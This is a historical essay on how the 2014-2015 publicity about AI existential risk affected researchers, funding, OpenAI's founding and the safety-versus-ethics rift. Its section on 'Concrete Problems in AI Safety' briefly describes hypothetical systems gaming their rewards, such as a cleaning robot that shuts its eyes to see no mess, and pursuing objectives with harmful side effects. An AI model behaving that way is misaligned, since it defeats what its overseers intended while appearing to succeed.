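A former researcher at a large technology company's AI laboratory supported part of this diagnosis in the comments. Colleagues there, the commenter said, found it distracting and rude to raise AGI safety over lunch, and anyone who did was marked as one of "those LessWrong people". But the commenter also thought that most engineers take their moral concerns from their social circle, which suggests that bluntness from unpopular outsiders might not help. Another reader did not find the existing arguments very strong, and suspected that they were widely accepted in Bensinger's circle because it attracted people who already believed them. If that reader was right, freer conversation would reveal honest disagreement as well as hidden worry.

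Bensinger's complaint also suggests that Musk's warnings had a limited effect. If Musk broke the silence about AI risk in 2014, it is odd that AI researchers were still nervous about the subject eight years later. Perhaps he made the subject respectable for journalists and investors but changed much less inside the laboratories.

The strongest challenge to Bensinger's advice came from a commenter who noted that Hawking's article appeared before *Superintelligence*, while Musk's tweet came after it and recommended it. The commenter accepted that Musk had a large effect and Hawking a small one, but asked whether Musk could have had that effect without the book. An Oxford philosopher had written a long, sober argument, a university press had published it, and major newspapers had reviewed it, so Musk and the journalists who followed him could cite a respectable source. On this reading, the conventional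 academic route produced much of the effect that Yudkowsky attributes to bluntness.

Bensinger answered that, from what he saw at MIRI, Hawking's article had a negligible effect and Musk's remarks had a huge one. He agreed that Bostrom's book had been extremely important, and granted that its success was "some evidence against the Elon Musk strategy". He thought the evidence was weak because the book, despite its academic tone, discussed very strange scenarios with little concern for what readers would find acceptable. Most later introductions, including Stuart Russell's, tried harder to sound normal.

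His reply makes the advice more modest. In 2014 the strange ideas, the academic tone and the brash endorsement all arrived within a few months, so nobody can tell from the timing what effect any one of them would have had alone. Hawking and Musk also differed in more than tone, since Musk's warning was short enough for a tweet and he ran technology companies.

An earlier online dispute was about what would count as successful publicity. After Bostrom's book became a bestseller, one of MIRI's defenders argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion had gone from crackpot status to serious discussion in about a decade, and counted this as a success in itself. He compared it with *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film on climate change, which reached ordinary citizens as a first step towards reaching politicians and industry. His opponent, a physicist who worked in machine learning, replied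 that even if every famous cosmologist wrote about AI risk, it would be worthless if AI researchers paid no attention. He thought they weren't paying attention, because they rarely cited MIRI's papers.

### The publicity did lasting damage

Yudkowsky also gave the harshest judgment of what followed. In the second half of 2021, he wrote in a Twitter thread about the social standing of billionaires that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance, so the net effect of their lives was their share of the harm "plus a rounding error". He believed there had been a "nascent spirit of cooperation" before the launch, a phrase that readers took up in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion of the tweet. He has not softened his view since, and Big Think quotes him telling the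 journalist Ezra Klein that the day OpenAI launched was when he "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this".

Yudkowsky explained his reasoning in a 2023 podcast interview. Musk had warned the world about summoning a demon, he said, and Musk's solution was "to put a demon summoning circle in every household". Yudkowsky thinks the danger is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that does what its makers intend, so it hardly matters who builds it. He thought OpenAI's founders had mistaken this for a problem of ownership. Giving everyone access would make sense if the danger were a secret elite controlling superintelligence. But even a careful team that managed to limit its system would have to keep others from copying it and removing the limits.

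The blogger Scott Alexander had made the same objection within a week of OpenAI's launch. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagined a nuclear weapon that would destroy half the world if its builder made any mistake. To stop any single country from monopolising the weapon, the world's elites send every household instructions for building one, which solves the political problem but kills everyone.

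A participant in the LessWrong discussion described the harms in more practical terms. The participant said OpenAI had strengthened the expectation that researchers publish their methods and share their models, which would put pressure on any laboratory that wanted to hold back. There were now two leading AGI laboratories instead of one, which made coordination harder. OpenAI's published work on large language models had also shown other companies that the technology could make money, which drew in more competitors. The participant admitted that other laboratories would probably have appeared anyway, and thought it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

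Others doubted that there had been much cooperation to wreck. One pointed out in the same discussion that countries barely manage to cooperate on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and expected AI to be harder because it offers such a large strategic advantage and changes so fast. When a later blog post claimed that everyone in the early 2010s had been trying to avoid an AI race, a reader asked who "everyone" was. The reader thought it certainly did not include Nvidia, the large technology companies or the universities, because hardly anyone there knew the argument. Another of Yudkowsky's critics preferred a world in which OpenAI and DeepMind led the field to one in which AGI came from a bank or a company that had never considered the danger, and credited Yudkowsky with the difference.

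The launch of OpenAI counts against the publicity only if the warnings helped cause it. In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky suggested two ways they might have. He recalled a conference on the risk of AI disaster, almost certainly the one in San Juan, which Musk had attended. Yudkowsky had hoped there that powerful people were finally taking notice. "And what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI," he said. He also thought Musk chose openness because Musk's friends had started calling him a Luddite as soon as he expressed any concern about AI.

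Both connections are Yudkowsky's reading of Musk's motives, but if either is right, it would change the old argument about quiet work. If OpenAI came out of the San Juan conference, the harm came from a closed meeting of selected people, the kind of outreach that advocates of quiet work usually preferred. If Musk was reacting to his friends' mockery, then ridicule did harm in a way those advocates had not described. It pushed him towards a project that sounded like technological progress, rather than silencing him or driving him from the subject.

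A wider version of the charge covers events before 2014. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described it in a 2021 interview and attributed it to Michael Nielsen. Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of concern about AI risk in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, was to help cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, but he thought the movement had given the possibility too little attention. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, so if Nielsen was right, part of the damage happened before the headlines.

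Other critics object to the warnings themselves, complaining that famous people from outside AI displaced the specialists. Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes examples from the press. One article contrasted Musk's "spooky stories" with the experience of researchers who struggle to make their systems work at all. Another presented Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built systems at Google and Baidu, as someone who knew the technology in a way that Musk and Hawking did not. The philosopher Don Howard complained in *Apocalyptomania*, a response to Musk's 2017 speech to American state governors, that people who predict catastrophe rarely spell out their argument in detail. His complaint is fair to a tweet or a remark about demons, but it hardly fits Bostrom's book.

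Some of these critics also think that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm that existing AI systems do, such as bias and surveillance. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls the hype about hypothetical existential risks "a misguided bet with our future". It criticizes longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. It warns that longtermism, taken to its extreme, would allow people to sacrifice the well-being of those alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. This criticism does not depend on whether Musk was sincere or researchers enjoyed the conference in Puerto Rico. If money and political attention are limited, even a polite and well-informed campaign about superintelligence could leave less for people whom AI is already harming.

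The two sets of concerns now have separate communities, usually called AI safety and AI ethics. Häggström (2024) recounts a November 2022 talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he had recently learned that the two groups "despise each other". Häggström thought this was overstated but regretted how much truth there was in it. The publicity of 2014 may have helped to create the hostility, but people who disagree about which harms matter most could have fallen out even if Musk had said nothing.

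These critics and Yudkowsky would want opposite remedies. He thinks powerful people heard the warning but failed to understand how serious it was, while the critics think those people took it too seriously. The critics would therefore see a large new fund for research on controlling superintelligence as further damage, whereas Yudkowsky would see it as repair.

### Whether Yudkowsky contradicts himself

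Yudkowsky credits Musk with breaking the silence and condemns what Musk did next. He says that he despaired in 2015, and the book in which he credits Musk appeared almost two years after OpenAI's launch, so he did not move from one view to the other as new facts came in. The two judgments are consistent because the passage in the book explains how people became able to discuss AGI, and they could use that freedom badly.

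Using the passage as advice, as Bensinger did, creates a problem. If Musk's bluntness brought attention to AI risk, that attention helped to create OpenAI, and OpenAI did more harm than everything else did good, then the best example of bluntness working also led to disaster. One writer on an effective altruism forum drew this conclusion in 2021, arguing that on Yudkowsky's view even a small part in making AI safety popular would outweigh any good the movement had done.

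Yudkowsky could answer that the harm came from Musk's remedy, and that people can warn bluntly without proposing to give everyone the technology. But speakers have little control over the remedies others choose, or even over what they will do themselves. Musk's remark about the demon was close to Yudkowsky's warning, and a little over a year later Musk was backing a new AI laboratory.

By 2023 Yudkowsky no longer justified candour by its results. He told his interviewers he mostly expected their conversation to do more harm than good, because listeners would come away with clever ideas that would not work. He spoke anyway because, he said, "when everything is in ruins, you might as well speak the truth".

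### The episode tests very little

A sceptic can accept most of these facts and still deny that they are strong evidence about the effects of publicity. The most useful events of January 2015 were the closed meeting in San Juan and its direct results: the open letter and, if Soares was right, Musk's money. Advocates of quiet work could count this as a success for their own method that happened to coincide with the headlines.

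The effects of the publicity are hard to separate from those of the quiet work. Musk was already worried before he went to the conference, and MIRI already believed that other institutes' publicity was making AI researchers curious. Some professors may have accepted the invitation because newspapers had made the subject important, and others because they wanted to correct the newspapers. In either case, the publicity would have helped bring people to a conference that no journalists attended.

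The sceptic's other argument is that progress in AI would soon have brought the danger to public attention without any warnings. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, made news in 2016, and ChatGPT made OpenAI widely known at the end of 2022. If events like these were bound to start the discussion, the warnings only started it earlier, and they can be credited or blamed only for what happened in the meantime.

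Yudkowsky's accounts lend this some support. He names recent news about AI as one reason nobody treated Musk's remark as a gaffe, so the same words might have failed a few years earlier. In 2023 he said that AI had become powerful enough for him to say what he had long thought without baffling people, which suggests that the technology had changed their reactions more than any campaign had.

But he also supplied the best argument on the other side. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that important inventions often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some leading scientists in the field. If that is true of AGI, waiting for progress to make the danger obvious could mean waiting too long. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite history, since people had been saying it was ten years away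 for longer than the reader had been alive. But those failed predictions could make the problem worse, because people who have heard many false promises may discount a correct one.

Progress also shows people what AI can do without showing them that it is dangerous. Someone who watched AlphaGo win could have thought only about the profits. More than eight years passed between Musk's tweet and ChatGPT, which is long enough to train a generation of doctoral students or to build a rival to DeepMind. Even if public attention was inevitable, what people did with those extra years mattered a great deal.

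### What they disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Letters, dates and publications can settle some of these questions, but others depend on what would have happened without the publicity.

- **Did AI researchers change what they worked on?** If only journalists and investors responded, the claim that speaking out worked becomes much weaker, and MIRI's critic was right to look at citations.
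- **Would the San Juan conference have attracted the same people and money without the headlines?** If so, its success belongs to quiet work. If researchers came because of the publicity, the closed meeting is partly a point in favour of speaking out.
- **How much cooperation was there before OpenAI?** Yudkowsky's charge needs an understanding between developers that could have lasted. A few friendly conversations between DeepMind and the small AI risk institutes would not have restrained the rest of the industry.
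- **Did the warnings lead Musk and Altman to found OpenAI?** The founders' stated reasons matter here, and so does whether they had private worries or commercial plans before the spring of 2014.
- **Did concern about superintelligence take attention from harms that were already happening?** The critics' case is strong if one displaced the other. It is weaker if coverage and funding for both grew together.
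- **How long would AI risk have stayed obscure?** A delay of one year would make the publicity almost irrelevant. If the subject would have waited for ChatGPT, Musk's bluntness could deserve credit for eight years of research, and blame for eight years of competition.

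## Whether AI researchers turned hostile or joined in

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that scientists who discuss a danger frankly among themselves will deny it once the public is listening. By January 2015 newspapers had been quoting Musk and Hawking for months, so if he was right, AI researchers should have been defensive. Nate Soares wrote on MIRI's blog that summer that he had arrived at the Puerto Rico conference expecting people to dispute that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. Instead he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a wish to work on them together.

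The guests were unrepresentative of their profession, because the organisers had picked them and several had taken the subject seriously for years. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had led the AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09, and DeepMind's founders had helped persuade Google to set up an ethics board. A researcher who thought the idea silly had little reason to spend four days discussing it. But Soares knew what kind of meeting it was and still expected an argument, so he had apparently misjudged even sympathetic researchers.

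The consensus he described was also loose, since someone who worried only about self-driving cars could agree that many challenges lay ahead. Meanwhile, researchers who were not in San Juan, and some who signed the letter that came out of the meeting there, were telling reporters that the danger was imaginary or absurdly remote.

### What the sceptics argued

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told everyone to relax in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (11 November 2014). He thought people had mistaken progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. A deep learning program could pick out pictures of cats, but it did not know what a cat was or how cats differ from dogs, and it did not want anything. Brooks suggested that the Roomba might have more intention than any other robot, because it came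 out on schedule, found its way around moved furniture and circled over dirt until the dirt was gone. Yet it treated people like any other obstacle and did not know that houses exist.

Brooks did not expect faster computers to close this gap. People had flown winged aircraft for over a century before anyone landed one on a branch like a bird, and that took new mathematics as well as computing power. He thought that a machine able to harm people deliberately would have to understand the physical world, handle tools better than people do and know people well enough to outwit them. He guessed that this would take centuries.

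Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI to show how poor the forecasts were. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and forecasters of every period tended to name a date 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that nobody knows, but that is as good a reason to distrust a forecast of centuries as a forecast of 20 years. He was also arguing against the fear of malevolent AI, and Bostrom's argument doesn't require malevolence. Armstrong's imaginary anti-virus program, for example, kills everyone without malice, to stop infected emails.

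Three days later the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) replied to Hawking and Musk in *The Myth Of AI*, published on Edge, a website where scientists debate one another. Lanier had worked on face recognition and loved it as engineering. He objected to the story that such programs were leading to a superior being, and compared that story to a religion with its own end of days. He said overpromising had repeatedly led to "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdraw and careers end. He also argued that cheap drones that fly around killing people would be equally deadly whether terrorists or an algorithm steered them, so society should worry about controlling the drones. This is a sensible point about weapons, but it is less reassuring about a system that could find its own means of doing harm, because nobody could list in advance the devices to control.

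The discussion Edge invited was framed partly as a response to Musk and Hawking. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) complained that some contributors had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book. A similar reply, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), explained that its two writers expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did. They wanted research to begin soon because they thought it would take several decades, as managing climate change does. The publicity had done some damage here. Sceptics were arguing against the claim that evil machines would arrive shortly, which they could have found in the headlines but not in Bostrom's book.

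Russell answered Brooks in the Edge discussion with an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell wrote that the step from impossible to possible may sometimes happen "not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours". Russell chose a case in which the expert was wrong, and Szilard did not demonstrate a fission reaction in uranium until 1939. Still, the example is a fair answer to anyone who treats an expert's confidence as a guarantee.

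He also described the danger in terms an engineer would recognise. Suppose a machine pursues an objective that depends on only *k* of *n* variables. It will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values, because doing so doesn't hurt the objective and may help it slightly. If people care about one of those variables, the result could be terrible even though the machine works as designed. Russell wanted AI researchers to treat preventing this as part of their own subject, as fusion researchers do with containment, and they could accept that proposal without feeling accused of anything.

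The sceptics' most popular line came from Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He pointed out that translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, so human-level AI would need quite different methods. He was more worried that machines would take people's jobs.

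Ng repeated the joke at a conference in December, this time about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, according to the Future of Life Institute. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, heard the Mars version again the following March. Russell eventually replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that AI researchers were more like people planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what it would breathe there. Russell's analogy is more accurate, because companies were trying to build human-level AI, while nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. But Ng also objected that he didn't yet know how to do useful work on the problem, which is a fair objection that Russell's analogy doesn't answer.

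Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, disagreed with the warnings more about the people building AI than about the machines. City AM's *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* quotes him as saying that a catastrophe was not impossible, but "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He rejected the view that people would have to be very clever to prevent it. His confidence depends on every capable builder being careful.

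Oren Etzioni objected that the popular fear of AI confuses intelligence with autonomy. A very intelligent program need not have a will of its own, but Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis doesn't require it to have one. The writer Ramez Naam put Etzioni's objection first in a collection of sceptical remarks by specialists in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), after noting that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers.

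AI researchers did not unite against the warnings. Etzioni and LeCun had signed the January letter, and both also signed the July letter against autonomous weapons. Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) argued in May that the two camps differed less than their quotations suggested, because the sceptics did not want to forbid research into the risks and the believers did not want to ban AI. The institute was running a grants programme for such research and so had a strong interest in finding agreement, but the signatures support its argument, at least for LeCun and Etzioni. The argument fits Brooks less well, since he called the worry "an immense waste of time".

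### The Luddite award

The response closest to what Yudkowsky had feared came from a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2015). On 21 December 2015 it nominated "alarmists" about AI, including Musk and Hawking, for its annual Luddite Award. Campaigners against autonomous weapons got a separate nomination. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, accepted that neither Musk nor Hawking was a Luddite, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he thought that talk of summoning demons frightened policymakers and the public, who might then support less AI research.

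Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied within three days in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide possible dangers to humanity rather than risk losing any funding. They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed the two open letters, and that biology and chemistry had flourished after scientists supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. They also thought a serious accident would slow AI more than any warning would.

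Their best evidence was that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years of public argument, so Atkinson's fear had not come true. Their main example was the billion dollars promised to OpenAI, announced thirteen days earlier, which Yudkowsky regards as the disaster of the whole episode. The alarmists still won the award on 19 January, with 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees, according to ITIF (2016). Anyone could take part, so the vote is very weak evidence of what AI researchers thought. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, published on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, opposed the award.

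### Workshops, papers and new centres

Professional bodies started putting the subject on their programmes. In January 2015 the AAAI's annual conference held its first workshop on AI, ethics and society, organised by Toby Walsh, and Soares gave a talk there. Russell spoke to about 500 people at the same conference about the long-term future of AI, according to Conn. The workshop took place only weeks after the closed meeting in San Juan, so its organisers must have begun planning it before then. They may have been responding to the headlines of 2014 or to older worries, but not to that meeting.

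That December the main machine-learning conference, NIPS, held a symposium on the social effects of the technology. One of its three panels was about when general AI might arrive, and another was about research priorities for making AI beneficial. The speakers included Ng, LeCun, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Cynthia Dwork, a privacy and fairness researcher at Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute helped to organise it, so some of the organisers already believed in the danger. Still, Ng and LeCun, two of the best-known sceptics, were debating the subject there a year after Brooks told everyone to relax.

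In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, led by Dario Amodei, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It gave researchers the first step that Ng had found missing. Amodei and his colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot and asked how it might cause an accident:

- It might knock over a vase because going around would be slower, and nobody had told it to care about vases.
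- It might shut its eyes if its makers rewarded it for seeing no mess.
- It might have to judge for itself whether it had done a good job, because people are too busy to check every time.
- It might try out new ways of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It might have learned habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory.

A doctoral student could study each of these problems on existing systems. The second is a small version of a machine that satisfies the letter of its instructions in a way nobody wanted. Amodei and his colleagues thought they could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and a reader who had never heard of Bostrom could follow the whole paper. MIRI had predicted in 2013 that clear technical problems would attract people who did not share its fears, and this paper is the best example. We can't tell from it whether the headlines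 helped, because some of the six had been interested in the danger before 2014, but they were writing for colleagues who had by then heard a great deal about it.

Universities also opened new centres. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley began work in 2016, as did the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, whose grant Russell and Tegmark had mentioned in their reply to Atkinson. The centres gave students a respectable place to work on the subject, which they had lacked in 2013. But the founders had been worried since before the headlines. Russell had been speaking out since 2013, and Huw Price, who led the Cambridge centre, was one of the founders of CSER.

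In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander called Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* "crystallized proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". The book is good evidence of Russell's own view, but asking other researchers is a better way to learn theirs.

### What researchers told the surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out the only substantial survey from just before the publicity. They received 170 replies from four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI society, and 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers in the field. They asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would one day exist and to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 24 percent to "extremely good", 28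 to "on balance good", 17 to "more or less neutral", 13 to "on balance bad" and 18 to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

Journalists misread these numbers. On the news site Slashdot, DaveS7 (2015), in *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, quoted a newspaper as reporting that 18 percent of the experts believed superintelligence would unleash a catastrophe. The figure is actually an average probability, which a few very worried people could have raised a lot. The sample makes this more likely, because people who attend AGI conferences are unusually interested in AGI. Among the most-cited researchers, the average for "extremely bad" was only 8 percent.

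To get better data, Etzioni surveyed a more distinguished group. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of important work. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the wording and the results. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni called anything over 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and in September he published the results under the headline that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat.

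Etzioni had not asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell made this objection with some heat in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, since Russell was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years". They noted that the same data could support the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also found Etzioni's dates consistent with Bostrom's. More than half of the most-cited researchers in the earlier survey had given at least a 15 percent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome, so a person could easily think the danger was both distant and real.

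In his response on 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he and his critics agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not withdraw his conclusion. The insult was the sort of hostility that advocates of quiet work had expected, but Etzioni publicly apologised for it within weeks.

The research group AI Impacts has since asked larger numbers of researchers about the same five outcomes. Its first survey, in 2016, went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that this seemed a good cross-section of the field, unlike Müller and Bostrom's sample.

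| Survey | Who replied | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 18% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI fellows | Arrival date only | 67.5% over 25 years, 25% never |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% |
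| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% |

The table's 18 percent and 5 percent can't be compared directly, because the first figure is an average and the later ones are medians, which a few very high answers hardly affect. In 2023 the average was 9 percent and the median 5. The surveys also questioned different groups, and most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer, so those with strong views may be overrepresented. No survey put the same question to the same kind of researcher before and after 2014, so the surveys cannot measure how the publicity affected opinion.

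The surveys are better evidence of where opinion stood afterwards. In 2016 AI Impacts showed respondents a version of Russell's argument about misplaced objectives. Seventy percent thought it described at least a moderately important problem, and only 11 percent said it wasn't a real problem. But more than 60 percent said that working on it now was less valuable, or much less valuable, than working on other problems in AI. Most researchers in 2016 thus held something like Ng's view, accepting that the problem was real but not considering it a priority.

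About half of the respondents in 2016 thought that society should put more effort into AI safety research, and by the summer of 2022 nearly 70 percent did. ChatGPT came out several months later, so it cannot explain the increase, although earlier language models might. The figure was about the same in 2023.

Even now, many specialists reject the danger without knowing the main argument for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two theses on which Bostrom's book rests. After a decade of publicity, far more experts shared the concern than knew this argument for it. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe still range from 99 percent, given by the computer scientist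 Roman Yampolskiy, to near zero, given by LeCun.

### Polite indifference

David Krueger entered deep learning in those years because he expected it to matter, and he was already worried about where it might lead. According to his 2026 memoir, most AI researchers at first "just did not want to hear about it". Bostrom's book did not help much, because they dismissed it as philosophy. Russell's standing should have helped, since his textbook was the field's main one, but the people around Krueger wrote him off as an outsider who practiced "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach based on logic and hand-written rules.

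A messenger with more standing might not have won researchers over. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had the standing in deep learning that Russell lacked, but Krueger remembers all three playing down the danger. He suspects that after years as underdogs, they didn't want to hear that success might be a bad thing just as their methods had begun to work. If he is right, a private warning would have been about as unwelcome as a public one.

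Krueger writes that by 2016 the open mockery had mostly stopped. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they said that was cool and told him about their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, whose beliefs a polite person avoids discussing. Bengio moved quickly from calling the idea nonsense to saying it was good that a few people were thinking about it, though more pressing problems came first.

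These are one man's memories of a few laboratories, written after events had strengthened his views. But they closely match the 2016 survey. They also suggest that respectability helped less than some advocates of publicity had hoped. The field accepted AI safety as a speciality, and most researchers then left it to the specialists. Krueger attributes the next change to large language models, which made the problems visible in widely used systems. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio, but not LeCun, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

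### The quarrel over present harms

Advocates of quiet work had worried about researchers who would defend AI against its critics, but they hadn't foreseen trouble from the critics themselves. There was little sign of such trouble for the first year or so. A whole afternoon of the San Juan programme was about jobs and wealth, and a leading researcher on fairness and a founder of DeepMind both took part in the NIPS symposium.

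In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, published a newspaper article called "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She wrote that warnings from people such as Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences, while distracting people from the discrimination already built into software for policing, hiring and advertising. She suggested that rich white men might well see a superintelligent predator as the biggest threat imaginable because the existing threats fell on other people. Krueger mentions the article as an early example of the rift that developed between AI safety and AI ethics. He blames the rift on the assumption that attention to one danger must take attention from the other.

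The publicity influenced Crawford's criticism more clearly than it did the dispute with Brooks or Ng. She was responding to the famous warnings and the money that followed them, and she would have had much less to object to if only a few mathematicians had been working quietly on the problem. Her complaint about who was speaking was also fair when applied to the most public part of the episode, where nearly all the prominent speakers were wealthy or eminent men.

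The quarrel had lasting effects on what researchers felt they could say at work. In the 2022 discussion of Bensinger's advice, the former industry researcher who described the awkward lunches thought that colleagues associated AGI safety with privileged people who ignored the struggles of others, but would readily act on harms that their friends already cared about. The commenter's example was an open letter condemning a programmer who had trained a language model on a hate-filled message board and used it to post over 30,000 messages there. The letter had just gathered many prominent signatures within a day. AI researchers were willing to criticize work in their own field publicly, but their reasons had little to do with Bostrom.

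### The newcomers

The fear that publicity would bring in the wrong people is the hardest to check, because nobody recorded why people came. MIRI's experience in 2015 was encouraging. After the San Juan conference, it ran a series of summer workshops for people interested in the problem, and by July two new researchers had agreed to join its research team of three. Russell and Selman became its advisers. Nearly 300 teams applied for the grants funded by Musk's gift, though some may have applied without caring much about the purpose of the money.

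Neither number measures quality, and no study seems to have compared people drawn in by the headlines with those persuaded privately. There is some support for an old warning from LessWrong's critics that people drawn to an interesting technical problem might go on to make AI more capable. Several of the researchers behind "Concrete Problems" later worked on both safety and capabilities. John Schulman had helped found OpenAI before the paper came out, and Amodei went on to lead a rival company, Anthropic. But they were gifted researchers whose safety work other people used, quite unlike the free-associating enthusiasts MIRI remembered from its early years.

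## Where the money came from and where it went

Teams applying for a share of Elon Musk's gift in 2015 asked for a total of about $105 million. In 2014, the organisations working explicitly on AI risk had spent less than $2 million. The publicity drew in donors and professors, who would probably have stayed away if it had made the subject ridiculous. It is harder to tell how much of the money would have come anyway, and whether the recipients did anything new with it.

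### The 2015 competition

Musk had pledged $10 million. The Future of Life Institute planned to award about $6 million of it in the first round and kept the other $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced the winners on 1 July. The 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million, including a contribution from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

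The Future of Life Institute has published several totals for these awards. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives a headline figure of $7.1 million, but the 37 amounts listed there add up to $6.70 million. The *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page on its current website gives $6.5 million. The table uses the report's itemised list and assigns each award to a row based on its title, so a few could reasonably go in a different row.

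| Kind of work | Awards | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 25 | $4.03 million | 60% |
| Bostrom's strategic research centre | 1 | $1.50 million | 22% |
| Law, policy, economics, ethics and forecasting | 7 | $0.72 million | 11% |
| Workshops, conferences and training | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

Apart from Bostrom, philosophers received little money in their own names. Much of the work on ethics was computer science. Three of the technical projects, at Duke, Padova and the University of Washington, received a total of $675,000 to build ethical principles into software. A planning program searches through possible sequences of actions but cannot distinguish harmful side effects from harmless ones, so the Washington team proposed giving it a set of social norms that it would not knowingly violate.

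Stuart Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, for work on machines that learn what people value. Tom Dietterich got $200,000 to study how a system could detect situations its designers never anticipated and then act cautiously. Paul Christiano, at Berkeley, got $50,000 to study how a system could do what its operator would have done if consulted, since asking a person to approve every decision is slow. The difficulty was ensuring that the system predicted the operator correctly.

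MIRI won $250,000 for its mathematical research and $49,310 for AI Impacts, a small forecasting project that it hosted at the time. MIRI and Bostrom's centre together received $1.8 million, a little over a quarter of the total. Most of the rest went to university researchers, including the sitting presidents of two of the main AI societies and a past president of one of them, who were evidently not embarrassed to take money for AI safety. But several of the best-known winners were not new to the subject. Russell and Francesca Rossi had helped to organise the San Juan conference, and Dietterich and Bart Selman had attended it.

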